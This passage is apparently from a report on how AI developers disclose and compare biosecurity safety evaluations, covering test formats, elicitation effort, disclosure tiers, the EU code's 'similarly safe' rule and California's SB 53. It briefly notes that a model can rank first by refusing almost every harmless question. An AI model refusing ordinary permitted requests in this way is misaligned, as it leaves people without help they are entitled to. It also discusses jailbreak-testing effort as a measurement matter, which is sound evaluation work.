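The format can change the conclusion even when one company tests its own models. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio didn't publish its advice to use the harder format until after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have known about it. But anyone who relied on the report would have missed a real increase in capability.

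Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the company's six results. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption, because the experts took the test in a harder format.

None of the reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A sample question is especially useful when a test is private. Anthropic's report covered a test of 33 private questions about bioweapons, and readers couldn't tell whether a model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps to answer them.

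These scores involve judgement. Two authors graded most of the tests separately, all three then settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. But Reed and colleagues applied their own standard to reports that predate it. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so their results are weak evidence about the system cards of late 2026.

### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

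Some omissions protect the public. A detailed account of a biology test could teach an attacker something, or draw attention to a method that few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has suggested how to divide the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers:

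| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, the models tested*, sample tasks*, the main findings* and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and vetted researchers | Complete threat models*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results* and the techniques used to enhance a model* |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model*, training data and private sets of questions |

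The asterisks mark information that may belong in a different tier if the results are sensitive.

Under the Forum's guidelines, the main findings normally include a model's accuracy on benchmarks and the general level of risk, with and without safeguards. This applies whether the test questions are private or public. A company can therefore keep every question secret and still publish the score, as Gray Swan does.

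A sensitive result can justify disclosing less. The Forum advises testers not to draw undue attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected, since that could attract attackers. But it favours naming a model that is already public, because outside experts can then help reduce the danger.

This reasoning sometimes justifies withholding a model's name, but it rarely justifies naming the model and withholding its score. When Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all, he had already given attackers the most useful fact. Adding the refusal rate, the number of questions and a list of the rival models would have helped attackers very little, while greatly helping everyone else judge his claim.

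The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need details to check such a claim, and the details are less hazardous if the claim is true. A developer makes a similar claim when it calls its own model safer because that model is less capable than a rival's, so it should disclose more for the same reason. Details about the rival's model may still be sensitive.

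STREAM and the Forum disagree most about elicitation. STREAM recommends that developers describe their techniques publicly, while the Forum would share them only with trusted networks, though it notes that many experts disagreed. To avoid publishing sensitive details, developers could publish the number of hours that testers spent, as the Forum suggests. They could also give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement about them in the system card, as STREAM suggests. With either approach, developers could still publish a sample question, as both STREAM and the Forum recommend.

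Canada's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice to companies, governments and academics that test models. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists five things evaluators should disclose at a minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. The institute advises withholding dangerous material, methods of attack and a large part of each set of questions. It points out that publishing even some questions can spoil a test, because a developer could use them to generate similar ones for training.

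The institute also wants almost every result to have a confidence interval. In its example, one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87. The 95% interval for the first runs from about 74% to 89%, and by the same method the second runs from about 79% to 92%. Even a question-by-question comparison would be inconclusive. Suppose the second model got the same 83 questions right, plus four more. When two equally good models differ on four questions, the same model gets all four right 12.5% of the time.

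### Gaps in the wider record

Poor reporting also occurs outside biology. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked by computer which details came with them. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the limit on answer length.

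Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

Ghosh and colleagues took many results from leaderboards and existing databases, so their collection may be missing settings that developers disclosed in their own reports. Their figures are better evidence of what readers will find in the usual sources than of everything developers have disclosed.

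Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from either the developer or outsiders, but not both. A reader therefore has nothing to check most scores against. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of those the gap between results was above the 5% that Ghosh and colleagues use as a warning level. A company that takes its rival's score from one source and its own from another could easily create a difference of that size, or hide one.

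Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on tests of AI agents. Buyers are therefore more likely to find an outsider's figure for safety than for agent performance, though they may still not learn how the outsider got it.

### What a comparison needs in addition

STREAM makes each developer describe its own tests. Two developers could both get full marks and still have used different questions, graders and settings, so a reader could understand both scores without being able to compare them. A claim that one model is safer than another needs the following as well:

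| Detail | What the tester should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Every model answered the same ones in the same format, and refusals counted the same way for all | Two models can tie in one format and be nine points apart in another, as o1 and o3 were |
| Grader | The same grader judged every model, and how often it was wrong about each | A grader that misreads one model's style makes that model look worse |
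| Attempts | Every model got the same number per question, and the tester combined them in the same way | A model attacked 50 times looks weaker than one attacked once |
| Variants | The exact version of each model, whether it was hosted or downloaded, and which safeguards were on | The test may compare one model's training with another's classifier |
| Dates | When the tester ran each model | A developer can compare its new model with a rival's outdated score, and hosted safeguards can change within days |
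| Elicitation | The hours, tools and computing budget spent on each model | The tester may have tried harder with one model than with another |
| Harmless questions | The share that each model refused | A model can come first by refusing almost everything |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each score, and the number of questions on which the models differed | Readers may take a chance difference for a real one |
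| Interests | Who chose the test, who ran it and who paid | Readers can't tell whether someone with a stake in the result chose a favourable test |

Some testers already publish part of this information. For example, SecureBio disclosed that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with biological content filtering switched off. Assessors that follow AEF-1 must disclose their funding.

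Equal elicitation is the hardest item to satisfy, because giving every model the same prompts isn't always fair. A developer may have spent months learning which prompts suit its own model. Letting testers look for the best prompts for each model is fairer, but then they need to put similar effort into each. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and each hour of work has a 5% chance of producing a jailbreak that works on most requests. A company's testers would have an 87% chance of finding one if they spent 40 hours on a rival's model, but only about a 10% chance if they spent two hours on their own. The company could then truthfully announce that its testers had broken only the rival's model.

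In a test of capability, extra work on a developer's own model biases the safety comparison against it by making it look more capable, and therefore more dangerous. If the developer still finds its model less capable than the rival's, the comparison is more convincing than it would be with equal effort. Publishing the hours spent on each model lets readers see which model the bias favors.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, makes related recommendations for safeguards, which STREAM doesn't cover in detail. It warns that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and include the share of harmless prompts that the safeguards block. It also recommends separate results for each major form in which a company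 offers a model.

Most of the items in the table are facts that a tester already has, and they would fit on a page, so disclosing them is little work even for a one-sentence claim in a launch post. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. But checking a grader separately on each model and giving each model similar effort take extra work. A company that hasn't done this can still publish its scores and say that they don't support a ranking.

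Companies may not adopt such a list voluntarily. Ghosh and colleagues observe that developers haven't widely used earlier forms and checklists, partly because filling them in duplicates work on system cards. Their system therefore collects the information automatically. This saves effort and shows what is missing, but the system can't recover a setting that the tester never published.

### The EU's rule on "similarly safe" models

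European rules give some comparisons between models a legal effect. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security rules, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), concern only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

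The code reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons. To serve as a reference, a model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code came out, or it has gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
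- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- Nothing else gives good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The two models must also have no known difference, for example in their safeguards, that would likely increase the risk.

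The code allows a company to use a rival's model as the reference, but the second condition makes this hard. A company counts as knowing enough about any model it developed itself. For anyone else's model, it would normally need the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Anthropic could hardly meet that condition for a closed OpenAI model that it can use only through a public service. A rival's open-weight model is a more realistic candidate, although Anthropic would still need to know enough about how the rival built and tested it.

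The main purpose seems to be to save companies from repeating work on related models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has to do very little extra work for them.

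The benchmark condition is weak in biology because two models that score near the maximum on an old test look equally capable, even if one could help an expert far more. The comparison's reliability depends on which benchmarks the company chooses and how hard it tries to bring out the new model's abilities.

The rule can also leave the public with less evidence. A company that relies on it doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for the new model, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also doesn't have to publish the summaries of its safety framework and model report that the code can otherwise require, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. "Similarly safe" in this sense is a reason for less testing and reporting, and a buyer shouldn't read it as a finding that one company's model is as safe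 as another's.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models or how they manage that risk. The largest of these developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

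*Catastrophic risk* here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model must also contribute to the incident in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. So a false claim that a chatbot rarely writes insults would fall outside the rule.

A remark like Amodei's about DeepSeek would probably also fall outside the rule, because it concerned another company's model. A developer's claim that its own model is the hardest to misuse for bioweapons is more likely to fall within the rule, since it describes the risk from that model. Such a claim could mislead even if every test result behind it were accurate, for example if the developer had spent 40 hours attacking each rival's model and two hours attacking its own.

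SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish the figures behind a comparison with a rival. But if a developer were accused of misleading the public, a record of the questions, variants, dates and hours spent on each model would be good evidence that its claim was reasonable.
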